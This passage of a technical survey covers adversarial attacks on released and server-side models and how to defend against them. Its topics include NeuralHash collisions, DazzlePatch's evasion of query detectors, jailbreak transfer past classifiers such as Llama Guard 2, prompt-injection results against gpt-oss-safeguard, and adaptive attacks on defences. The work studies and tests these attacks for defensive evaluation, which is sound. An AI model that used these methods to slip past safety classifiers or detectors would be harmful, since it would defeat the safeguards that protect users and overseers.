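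### NeuralHash and a second check on the server

Apple planned for such an attack in 2021, when it proposed a system to find known images of child sexual abuse among photos that users upload to iCloud. The phone would use an algorithm called NeuralHash to calculate a perceptual hash of each photo, a short code that should stay the same when someone resizes or crops the picture. It would compare this code with an encrypted database of codes for known images (Apple, 2021). Apple's servers could read the results only after an account exceeded a threshold, initially about 30 matches. Reviewers would then look at low-resolution copies of the matching photos before Apple reported anyone.

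In a test on 100 million unrelated photographs, Apple found three false matches, but this measured only accidental errors. NeuralHash was already on people's devices, and in August 2021 programmers extracted it and made collisions, which are different pictures with the same code. Someone could in principle make harmless pictures match the database in this way and plant them in another person's account. The threshold of thirty matches gives little protection against this, since an attacker who can forge one match can forge the rest. Encrypting the database hides which codes to aim for, though the security blog Educated Guesswork points out that anyone who knows of an image in the database could calculate its code.

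Apple planned to run a second hash on its server to reject harmless pictures that someone had altered to fool NeuralHash. In a passage that Educated Guesswork quotes, Apple says it would check the matching pictures with this "second, independent perceptual hash" before anyone reviewed them. Because the second hash would run only on the server, an attacker could not extract it from a phone.

The second hash's independence from NeuralHash matters because pictures forged to fool one hash can also fool a similar one. Suppose the second hash wrongly matches one unrelated picture in a million. If it has nothing in common with NeuralHash, a forged picture is no more likely to match than any other, so thirty forgeries would produce an average of 0.00003 matches. If it were a compressed copy of NeuralHash, most of the forgeries would probably pass both checks.

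This arrangement protects people from false accusations, but it doesn't make banned pictures harder to hide. Apple would have acted only if both hashes matched, so someone hiding a picture needed to fool only NeuralHash, which they could inspect. A developer more worried about evasion should block a picture if either model flags it. The attacker then has to fool both models, including the one they have never seen. This also raises the number of false alarms. If each model wrongly blocks 1% of harmless pictures and their errors are unrelated, together they block about 2%.

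The second hash was never needed to stop a real forgery. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, researchers at KU Leuven, write that Apple withdrew the proposal after criticism over privacy and security, but that NeuralHash remains on all Apple devices for an undisclosed purpose.

### Limits on queries

A service can slow query attacks by limiting how many inputs each account can send. In Hong and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, an attacker with no surrogate needed about 600 queries per success, while one with a quantized copy needed 14. If a service accepted 100 pictures per account per day, the first attacker would succeed about once every six days, and the second about seven times a day. Either could go faster by using more accounts, which is why some services ask for a phone number or a payment card.

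The service can also return only a label, without confidence scores. Suppose a tiny change to a picture lowers the model's confidence in "cat" from 90% to 89.8%. An attacker who sees the scores learns that the change helped and can build on it. An attacker who sees only the label can't tell whether the change helped unless the label changes. Label-only attacks therefore need more queries, because the attacker has to find the boundary between two labels and search along it. But honest customers lose the scores too, and some need them to decide which cases a person should check.

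None of these measures stops an example that transfers on the first try, because the attacker sends only one picture from one account and needs no scores in return.

Limits are more useful when transfer is unreliable, so a developer who has reduced transfer has more reason to ban accounts quickly. With the unpaired CIFAR-10 copy, roughly 9% of transferred pictures would succeed. If a service bans an account after five blocked uploads, an attacker who tries a different picture each time has about a 38% chance of getting at least one through before the ban. With an ordinary quantized copy, the first picture would almost certainly get through.

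### Detectors that compare each query with earlier ones

A query attack sends the server many versions of the same picture, so a detector can check for similar queries. AdvQDet, one of the strongest detectors, converts each picture into a list of numbers that describes its content and compares it with the lists for earlier pictures. If the cosine similarity is above a threshold, AdvQDet flags the query and returns the answer it gave for the most similar earlier picture, so the attacker can't see the effect of the latest change. It usually detects an attack by the third query. Its developers estimate that storing 100 queries for each of a million users would take about 95 gigabytes.

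In *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Ali, Azad and colleagues tested AdvQDet and two other detectors whose developers had reported that a leading attack on such systems never succeeded. Their new attack, DazzlePatch, places the part of the picture that the attacker is altering inside a different background for each query, so successive queries look less alike. The attacker restores the original surroundings at the end.

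The table shows the share of 200 ImageNet pictures for which each attack got past AdvQDet. Each run allowed up to 700 queries. Repeated runs simulate an attacker who stops when detected and starts again from another account or after the detector has cleared its memory.

| Runs so far | Largest change per colour value (of 255) | Square attack | DazzlePatch | DazzlePatch against random cropping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
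| 1 | 13 | 14.0% | 21.0% | 11.0% |
| 10 | 13 | 24.5% | 39.0% | 21.5% |
| 22 | 23 | 49.0% | 75.5% | 49.0% |

AdvQDet detected 99.7% of the queries in the Square attack, but only 41% to 55% of those in DazzlePatch. The last column shows the effect of an extra defence, in which the server randomly crops and resizes each picture. Cropping removes some of the changing background, so the queries look more alike, and detection rose to between 56% and 69%. After 22 runs, cropping had lowered DazzlePatch's success rate by 26.5 percentage points, or about a third. An attacker could recover some of this by raising the limit to 5,000 queries and making other adjustments, which increased success in a single run from 11% to 17%.

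All these attacks changed the pictures more than Hong and colleagues allowed, so the success rates would probably be lower under their limit.

The Square attack's results are more relevant to a developer who has released a model. A detection rate of 99.7% leaves only about two undetected queries in a run of 700, yet the attack succeeded on nearly half of the pictures after 22 runs. With its standard settings, it succeeded on 4.5% of pictures in one run, always with the first query. A detector has nothing to compare with the first query, and Ali and colleagues say that these systems aren't designed to stop such successes. They gave their attacker no surrogate, and an attacker with a close copy of the server model could be far more likely to succeed with that first query. Ali and colleagues note that nobody has systematically tested these detectors against transfer attacks.

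Detectors can also mistake ordinary use for an attack. On a set of German traffic signs, AdvQDet wrongly matched 91% of 30 km/h speed limit signs to images of other signs. A stricter threshold reduced this to 32%. After a match, AdvQDet repeats the answer it gave for the earlier image, so a user could get the wrong speed limit.

### Separate classifiers for language models

Angell and colleagues call for safeguards outside the model, such as the filters that developers run alongside it. These filters are often classifiers. An input classifier checks the prompt before it reaches the model and can block it. An output classifier checks the answer as well, which helps when the purpose of a prompt is clear only from the answer. A jailbreak then has to get past the classifier as well as work on the model. If a prompt has a 40% chance of working on the model and a 28% chance of passing the classifier,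 and the two are independent, it has about an 11% chance of doing both. In practice the combined chance may be higher, because a disguise that works on one may also work on the other.

*Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2026) measured how well Llama Guard 2, a classifier that Meta released in 2024, detects jailbreaks. When it read only the prompts, it caught 71.6% of the jailbreak prompts that AutoDAN, an automated method, had written for Llama-3-70B. It wrongly flagged about 2% of harmless prompts, while a simpler filter that looks for improbable text flagged 12%.

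Checking a prompt took 0.3 to 0.4 seconds. Checking the answer meant waiting until the model had finished it, which took more than five minutes with one of the three target models on the researchers' hardware.

*Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes how OpenAI combines fast and slow classifiers. In areas such as biology and self-harm, small, fast classifiers that rarely miss relevant content select what needs a closer look. A larger model called Safety Reasoner then checks that content against a written policy. In some recent launches, this reasoning has used up to 16% of total computing power.

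### When the developer releases the classifier too

Releasing a version of the server's classifier lets attackers use it to develop attacks on the classifier, just as they use a released smaller model to attack the server model. For example, a company that screens its service with an unmodified copy of Llama Guard 2 gives attackers white-box access to its filter.

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, two classifiers it had fine-tuned from its gpt-oss models. OpenAI describes them as "an open-weight implementation of an approach we developed internally", which is the approach behind Safety Reasoner. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* suggests a closer connection by referring to "the internal version of gpt-oss-safeguard". OpenAI does not say in either place that the released and internal classifiers share weights or training data.

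OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) lists them as separate models with different scores. In OpenAI's hardest test, a classifier had to judge each text correctly under several policies at once. Safety Reasoner did so for 52.2% of texts, the larger released model for 46.3% and the smaller one for 43.6%. On an older set of moderation examples, the three were practically equal, with F1 scores of 82.8% to 82.9%. (F1 combines the share of harmful texts that a classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.)

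These scores don't show whether the classifiers make the same mistakes, and OpenAI reports no test of whether text written to fool gpt-oss-safeguard also fools Safety Reasoner.

Both of these classifiers take the policy as an input, which may limit how much an attacker can learn from the released model. The attacker still has to guess the policy that OpenAI applies on its servers. OpenAI can also change that policy without retraining Safety Reasoner, which could make the attacker's preparations out of date.

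A classifier that follows written instructions is vulnerable to instructions placed in the text it screens. OpenAI tested whether a user's message could make the released models override the developer's instructions. The larger model kept following the developer's instructions 72.8% of the time and the smaller one 51.2%, both worse than the gpt-oss models they came from. The models were tested as chatbots, so the rates may differ when they classify text.

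### Screening prompts with small draft models

Cai and colleagues proposed using the transfer of jailbreaks as a warning signal. If a prompt that works on a large model also tends to work on a small one, the developer can run each prompt through a small "draft" model first and examine the output. Their draft models were OPT-125M and SmolLM-135M, which each have less than a five-hundredth as many parameters as the 70-billion-parameter Llama they were protecting.

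The draft model writes 20 answers to the prompt, and Llama Guard 2 checks each one together with the prompt. If it classifies more than 15% of them (at least four) as unsafe, the service refuses the request. Otherwise, the service passes the prompt to the large model. The quality of the drafts hardly matters because users never see them.

To test whether the signal was strong enough, Cai and colleagues generated about 30,000 jailbreak prompts against three large models and ran them on six small ones. Transfer depended heavily on how the prompts were made. Up to 88% of GCG prompts transferred between some pairs of models, while the highest rate for AutoDAN was 53% and most were below 20%. Harmless prompts almost never led to an unsafe draft, though, so a detector could still treat even a few unsafe drafts in twenty as suspicious.

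With OPT-125M as the draft model, the method reduced missed attacks by an average of 32.4% compared with Llama Guard 2 reading only the prompt. The reduction was 57% for GCG but only 7.7% for AutoDAN. Cai and colleagues give the detection rates only in a chart, and they don't make clear whether these reductions are relative or in percentage points. If the average for AutoDAN applied to its prompts for Llama-3-70B, detection would rise from 71.6% to about 74% if the reduction is relative, or 79% if it is in percentage points.

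In the main results, accuracy on harmless prompts is 98%, the same as for Llama Guard 2 alone, which means a false-alarm rate of about 2%. An appendix reports an accuracy of only 95% at a threshold of 20%, although that threshold should cause fewer false alarms than the 15% used in the main test. A service that handles a million harmless prompts a day would wrongly refuse about 20,000 of them at the first rate and 50,000 at the second. The harmless prompts were ordinary writing, reasoning and knowledge questions. Legitimate questions about poisons or computer security would probably trigger more false alarms.

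The method added little delay. It rejected attacks in 0.4 to 1.4 seconds, far less time than the large model takes to give a full answer.

This detector may work for a reason other than transfer. Meta trained OPT-125M to continue text, not to refuse harmful requests, so a jailbreak has no refusals to overcome. An unsafe draft may show only that the prompt is about something harmful, which is plainer in the draft than in the disguised prompt. Running the same harmful requests without a jailbreak would help separate the two explanations. If transfer is not the reason, a draft model with good safety training would be a worse detector, and the newer SmolLM2 models did produce fewer unsafe answers to GCG prompts.

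A developer who adopts this method should not use its own released model for the drafts, because an attacker could then check in advance which prompts would pass. The published version has the same weakness, since anyone can download OPT-125M, SmolLM-135M and Llama Guard 2 and run the whole screen themselves. Cai and colleagues did not test prompts written to fool the large model but not the draft model, but they argue that such prompts would be difficult to write because the two models divide text into different tokens.

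## How the defences hold up against attackers who know them

An adaptive evaluation tests a defence against attackers who know how it works and design their attacks around it. Many researchers instead run existing attacks with their standard settings. Those settings suit older defences, so an attack may fail on a new one even though a small change would make it work. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) therefore treats resistance to non-adaptive attacks as necessary but not sufficient.

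### Defences that hid their gradients

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) is the best-known demonstration. It examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Their developers all claimed that the defences withstood white-box attacks. Seven relied on depriving the attacker of a useful gradient, so PGD failed to find adversarial examples that still existed.

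The seven defences hid their gradients in three ways. Some included a step with no usable gradient, some changed each input at random, and some ran such a long chain of calculations that the gradients shrank to nothing or grew out of control. Athalye and colleagues got round the first by using a smooth approximation of the step when calculating gradients, the second by averaging the gradient over many random changes, and the third by rewriting the problem to avoid the long chain. Six of the defences then kept between 0% and 9% accuracy, and the seventh kept 55%. Adversarial training with PGD kept 47% on CIFAR-10, and the researchers saw no sign that it hid its gradients.

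They also listed five warning signs of hidden gradients:

- a one-step attack beats an attack with many steps
- a black-box attack beats a white-box attack
- an attack with no limit on the change still fails on some images
- random guessing finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss
- a larger limit on the change doesn't raise the success rate

Other researchers began to treat a defence as sound if it showed none of the listed signs of gradient obfuscation. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) points out that the list doesn't cover every case.

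In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen defences, even though their developers had tried to evaluate them against adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have broken all thirteen, and the team concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) qualifies that conclusion by describing a tool that assembles an attack for each defence from reusable parts. On 10 of 24 defences, the tool found 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial examples than the best standard tool, and it did about as well or better on the rest.

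### The same problem in language models

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions that an outsider plants in material the model reads). The original tests of most of these defences had put the attacker's success rate near zero, but they used fixed lists of known attacks or general-purpose searches with little computing power. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

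Two of the defences change only the prompt, by marking trusted text or repeating the user's request. Attacks from a standard test set succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, while an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. In an online competition with over 500 participants, people found successful attacks for every scenario.

Nasr and colleagues consider gradient-based attacks on text unreliable and recommend methods that change the wording directly. GCG is gradient-based, so a developer who finds that GCG strings don't transfer from its released model to its server model has tested only a weak attack. But all 12 defences protect a model from inputs sent to that same model, so these results don't show how much a released model increases the risk.

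### Whether unpairing only hides the gradients

Hong and colleagues tested similarity-unpairing with FGSM, PGD and P-RGF, but didn't redesign these attacks to get round the defence. All three rely on the released model's gradient, which unpairing alters. The good results on CIFAR-10 could therefore mean either that the released model now has different weaknesses from the server model, or that the two still share weaknesses but the released model's gradient no longer points to them.

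A one-dimensional example shows how the second could happen. Suppose an attacker can change one colour value by up to 0.031 (8/255) in either direction, and a change of x raises the loss by x. Fine-tuning then adds a small ripple:

L(x) = x − 0.02 · sin(100x)

At the upper limit the ripple is almost zero, so the largest change still raises the loss by 0.031. But the slope at the starting point is now −1 instead of 1. PGD with steps of 2/255 starts in the wrong direction, gets stuck near a small peak and raises the loss by only about 0.006. An attacker who averages the slope over the whole range recovers the original value of 1.

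Attacking the unpaired model with its own gradients is a useful check. Unpairing doesn't train a model to resist adversarial examples, so if PGD fails on that model, its gradients are probably hidden. Hong and colleagues report results for this kind of attack only on undefended models, where PGD reduced every released model's accuracy to about zero.

Attacks that succeed on the unpaired model wouldn't show whether it still shares weaknesses with the server model, because it could have gained new weaknesses while keeping the old ones. The developer should also make adversarial examples on the server model and run them on the unpaired one. If they work, the models still share weaknesses. The developer can make these examples because it has both models' weights, but an outside attacker can't.

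The published results contain some indirect evidence. If unpairing changes the gradient only near original pictures, it should weaken FGSM more than PGD, because PGD computes most of its gradients on altered pictures.

| Released model | RFR (FGSM) | RFR (PGD) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 copy, fine-tuned without the penalty | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 copy, unpaired with a weight of 1 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
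| CIFAR-10 copy, unpaired with a weight of 10 | 0.22 | 0.86 |
| CIFAR-10, quantized and unpaired | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet, quantized and unpaired | 0.43 | 0.91 |

On ImageNet, and on CIFAR-10 with the larger weight, PGD recovered most of what FGSM lost. The shared weaknesses remained, and PGD could reach them in a few steps from the original picture. The penalty may not fully explain this pattern, since 200 passes of ordinary fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 also lowered the FGSM figure to 0.54 and left PGD's at about 1.

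The best CIFAR-10 copy looks different, because ten steps of PGD did no better than the single step of FGSM. PGD normally does much better. For instance, examples made on an attacker's own new ResNet50 have an RFR of 0.17 with FGSM and 0.66 with PGD. Either the copy has different weaknesses or its gradient misleads PGD across the whole permitted range, but the table can't show which.

### The floor under the attacker's success

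The best unpaired copy did worse as a surrogate (FR 15%, RFR 0.09) than a new ResNet50 (82% and 0.66), and worse than no surrogate at all (FR 28%). A sensible attacker would discard it. Releasing a model doesn't take any options away, so

success after release = the larger of (best attack using the released model, best attack without it)

The second term is a lower bound. Hong and colleagues don't make this argument, but it follows from their tables. The 15% figure shows how badly one attack performs when its prior is misleading, which doesn't mean that the server model is safer than before.

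The next table applies the rule to other unpaired models. The last two columns, calculated from the published rates, show how many points the release adds for each type of attacker.

| Unpaired model | FR | Added for an attacker with no surrogate | Added for an attacker with a new ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, quantized | 74% | 46 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, pruned | 81% | 53 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, distilled ResNet18 | 43% | 15 | 0 |
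| ImageNet, quantized | 97% | 59 | 10 |

On CIFAR-10, unpairing removed the advantage for a well-prepared attacker but left most of it for an unprepared one. On ImageNet, even the prepared attacker gained. However, the ten-point difference is uncertain because results with a new ResNet50 varied by about six points between runs.

The floor also depends on how good the unaided attack is. Sitawarin and colleagues ran the Square attack, which uses no surrogate, on an undefended CIFAR-10 model. The model's accuracy fell from 96.3% to 36.6% with 100 queries per image and to 0.2% with 1,000. Hong and colleagues' unaided attack, P-RGF without a prior, fooled the server on only 28% of images with 4,000 queries. The two tests used different networks and perhaps different limits on how much an image could be changed, but a gap this large suggests that P-RGF without a prior is a poor substitute for the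 best unaided attack.

If an attacker without the released model can succeed on nearly every image within 1,000 queries, a release would do measurable harm only when attackers are limited to fewer queries. In that case, the hundredfold increase that Hong and colleagues report partly reflects a weak baseline.

### Rebuilding the similarity

An attacker doesn't have to use the released model unmodified. Unpairing barely changes the model's outputs on ordinary images, and those outputs contain much of the information the attacker wants.

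Hong and colleagues' results suggest one way to exploit this. When they distilled a ResNet18 from an unpaired copy of the server model, the student didn't inherit the protection. With the student as a surrogate, the query attack succeeded on 94% of images after an average of 414 queries, compared with 82% and 864 queries when the surrogate was a new ResNet50. They tested this distillation as a defence, but an attacker who downloads an unpaired copy could distil a student from it in the same way without querying the server.

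The distilled student beats the floor by 12 points, which weakens the case that a well-unpaired copy is harmless. However, the attacker needs suitable pictures, and Hong and colleagues had the original training set. Results with the new ResNet50 also varied by about seven points between runs, so the 12-point gap could be partly luck.

The attacker could also fine-tune the released model on the server's answers to ordinary pictures. Angell and colleagues found that similar training made jailbreaks transfer better between language models, but no study covered here has tested this on an unpaired image classifier. Sitawarin and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who used the server to label a training set might get past PubDef too.

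Lukyanov, Perminov and colleagues (2024) extend the idea in *Model Mimic Attack*. Their attacker trains a student on the server's scores, makes an adversarial example on the student and tries it on the server. If it fails, the attacker adds the picture and the server's scores for it to the training data, retrains the student and tries again. Each retraining corrects the student in the area where the attacker is searching.

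They prove that this eventually works under three assumptions:

- the student can always match the server closely on every picture collected so far
- the attacker can always find an adversarial example for the student
- the difference between the two models never changes too steeply from one picture to the next

The proof relies on all the failed examples lying within a limited distance of the original picture. If the attacker keeps trying, a new example must eventually land very close to an old one. The student has already learned to match the server's output there, so an example that fools the student also fools the server.

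The proof doesn't make the attack practical, because "eventually" could be a very long time. In 3,072 dimensions, a ball can hold more than 2³⁰⁷² points that are all at least half its radius apart. However, Lukyanov and colleagues report that the attack compared well with other black-box attacks in their experiments. They trained their students from scratch, and starting from an unpaired model might be faster or slower. The attack's later queries are variations on one picture, which a query detector might notice.

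### Reversing the gradient

Because unpairing can make the two gradients point in opposite directions, an attacker can also make a second version of each example by stepping against the released model's gradient. Testing this version takes one more upload.

P-RGF already corrects for the sign of the cosine between the copy's gradient and the server's, so Hong and colleagues' query results are a partial test of whether that cosine is negative. If it had been strongly negative for the best CIFAR-10 copy, the query attack should have succeeded on far more than 15% of images. That copy's gradient was probably close to perpendicular to the server's wherever the attack used it. Hong and colleagues do not list cosines for any unpaired model in their tables or report a transfer attack with the sign reversed.

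### Stronger transfer attacks and several surrogates

FGSM and ten-step PGD are basic attacks. Later methods add momentum, which carries part of each step over to the next, or average the gradient over shifted, resized or blended versions of the picture. Averaging is a natural way to attack unpairing, because it cancels ripples that exist only near the original picture. Hong and colleagues didn't test these methods.

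PubDef has been tested much more broadly. Sitawarin and colleagues ran 11 attack algorithms against it, including several of these newer methods. Plain PGD did better than average, so a more elaborate attack isn't always stronger.

They also combined surrogates by averaging the raw scores within each of three groups of four public models, then running all 11 algorithms on each group. The best of these 33 attacks reduced PubDef's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 91.7%, whereas the best attack from a single surrogate reduced it to 88.6%. Simple averaging therefore didn't help the attacker, but they left more sophisticated combinations for later work.

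An attacker facing an unpaired release could combine it with their own surrogate. If the released model's gradient has a cosine of 0.1 with the server's, the surrogate's has a cosine of 0.3, and the two are perpendicular to each other, the best combination captures 0.01 + 0.09, or 10%, of the squared length of the server's gradient. The surrogate alone captures 9%, so even a poor released model can help the attacker slightly.

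### Comparing successive releases

Developers update their models, and an attacker can keep every version. Hong and colleagues say it is unknown whether several slightly different releases would make the server model more vulnerable, or even break unpairing without a stronger attack.

A simple calculation shows why they might. Suppose each release's gradient has length 1 and a cosine of a with the server's gradient, and the remaining parts of the gradients have nothing in common. If the attacker averages k releases, the cosine becomes

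a / √(a² + (1 − a²)/k)

If each release has a cosine of 0.1, the average over ten releases has a cosine of 0.30 and captures about nine times as much of the squared gradient as one release does. Averaging doesn't help if the developer has brought the cosine exactly to zero. It also helps less if the same fine-tuning procedure leaves every release with similar errors, which seems likely. Nobody has measured this on real unpaired models in the work covered here.

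An older, undefended release is a more immediate problem. Hong and colleagues advise treating any server model as insecure once its developer has released a smaller version made from it. Training the server model further may not make the old release harmless. When they fine-tuned a copy of the CIFAR-10 model for 200 passes through the data, as many as in its original training, PGD examples made on the copy still had an RFR of about 1 on the original. The average number of queries rose only from 20 to 70.

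### A test before release

To claim that a release is safe for the server model, a developer has to compare the best attacks that use the released model with the best attacks that don't. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) is a partial precedent, as it tests nine defences against adaptive black-box attackers of different strengths.

| Attacker | Without the released model | With the released model |
|---|---|---|
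| Sends one picture | Transfer from public models and from a newly trained surrogate | The same, plus the released model, with averaged and reversed gradients |
| Sends many queries | Square, and P-RGF with each of those surrogates | The same, plus the released model as a prior |
| Trains on the server's answers | A new surrogate trained on a fixed number of answers | The released model fine-tuned on the same answers, and new students distilled from it |
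| Collects old models | Earlier public models for the task | The developer's earlier releases, alone and combined |

The surrogates should include both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, because Fenaux and colleagues found that a mismatch between surrogate and target makes attacks look weaker than they are. Both sides of the comparison need equal computing power and equal effort in tuning the attacks.

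Testers should report how often attacks succeed after 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries per picture. The low limits represent a service that bans users quickly, and the high ones represent an attacker with many accounts. Testers should separately count the queries used to train a surrogate, because the attacker can reuse the surrogate for every later picture.

For each limit, the report should give the success rate of the best single attack and the share of pictures on which at least one attack worked. The first number underestimates the success of an attacker who can tell which method suits a picture, and the second overestimates the success of one who can't. The report should also give the average number of queries for successful attacks only. Other measurements would help outsiders interpret the results: the released model's ordinary accuracy, its accuracy under attacks that use its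 own gradients, the success rate against it of examples made on the server model, and the cosine between the two models' gradients, including its sign.

The developer should decide in advance how large an increase in the success rate is acceptable. Suppose the limit is 2 percentage points and the true increase is zero. With success rates near 50% and separate samples of 1,000 images, the one-sided 95% margin of error is about 3.7 points, so the test couldn't show that the increase is within the limit. Reducing the margin to 2 points would take about 3,400 images per sample, or fewer if both measurements used the same images. Variation between training runs may matter more than the number of images, so the developer should repeat the whole process, including unpairing, several times.

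Tramèr and colleagues broke many defences that had passed their developers' own adaptive tests, so people who didn't build the defence should design some of the attacks. Athalye and colleagues note that one successful attack breaks a defence, so a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. A developer can honestly claim only that the release helped particular attackers by no more than a stated amount at particular query limits. The defence needs to be tested again after a new release or a change to the server model.

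For a language model, testers should use the strongest open models from other companies as the baseline. They would prepare jailbreaks on those models and on the released one, using automated searches, published techniques and skilled people, then compare how often the two sets succeed against the server model after 1, 10 and 100 attempts per request. They should do this with the server's filters on and off, to separate the model's own resistance from the filters' effect. They should also check the answers counted as successes by hand, as Nasr and colleagues did.
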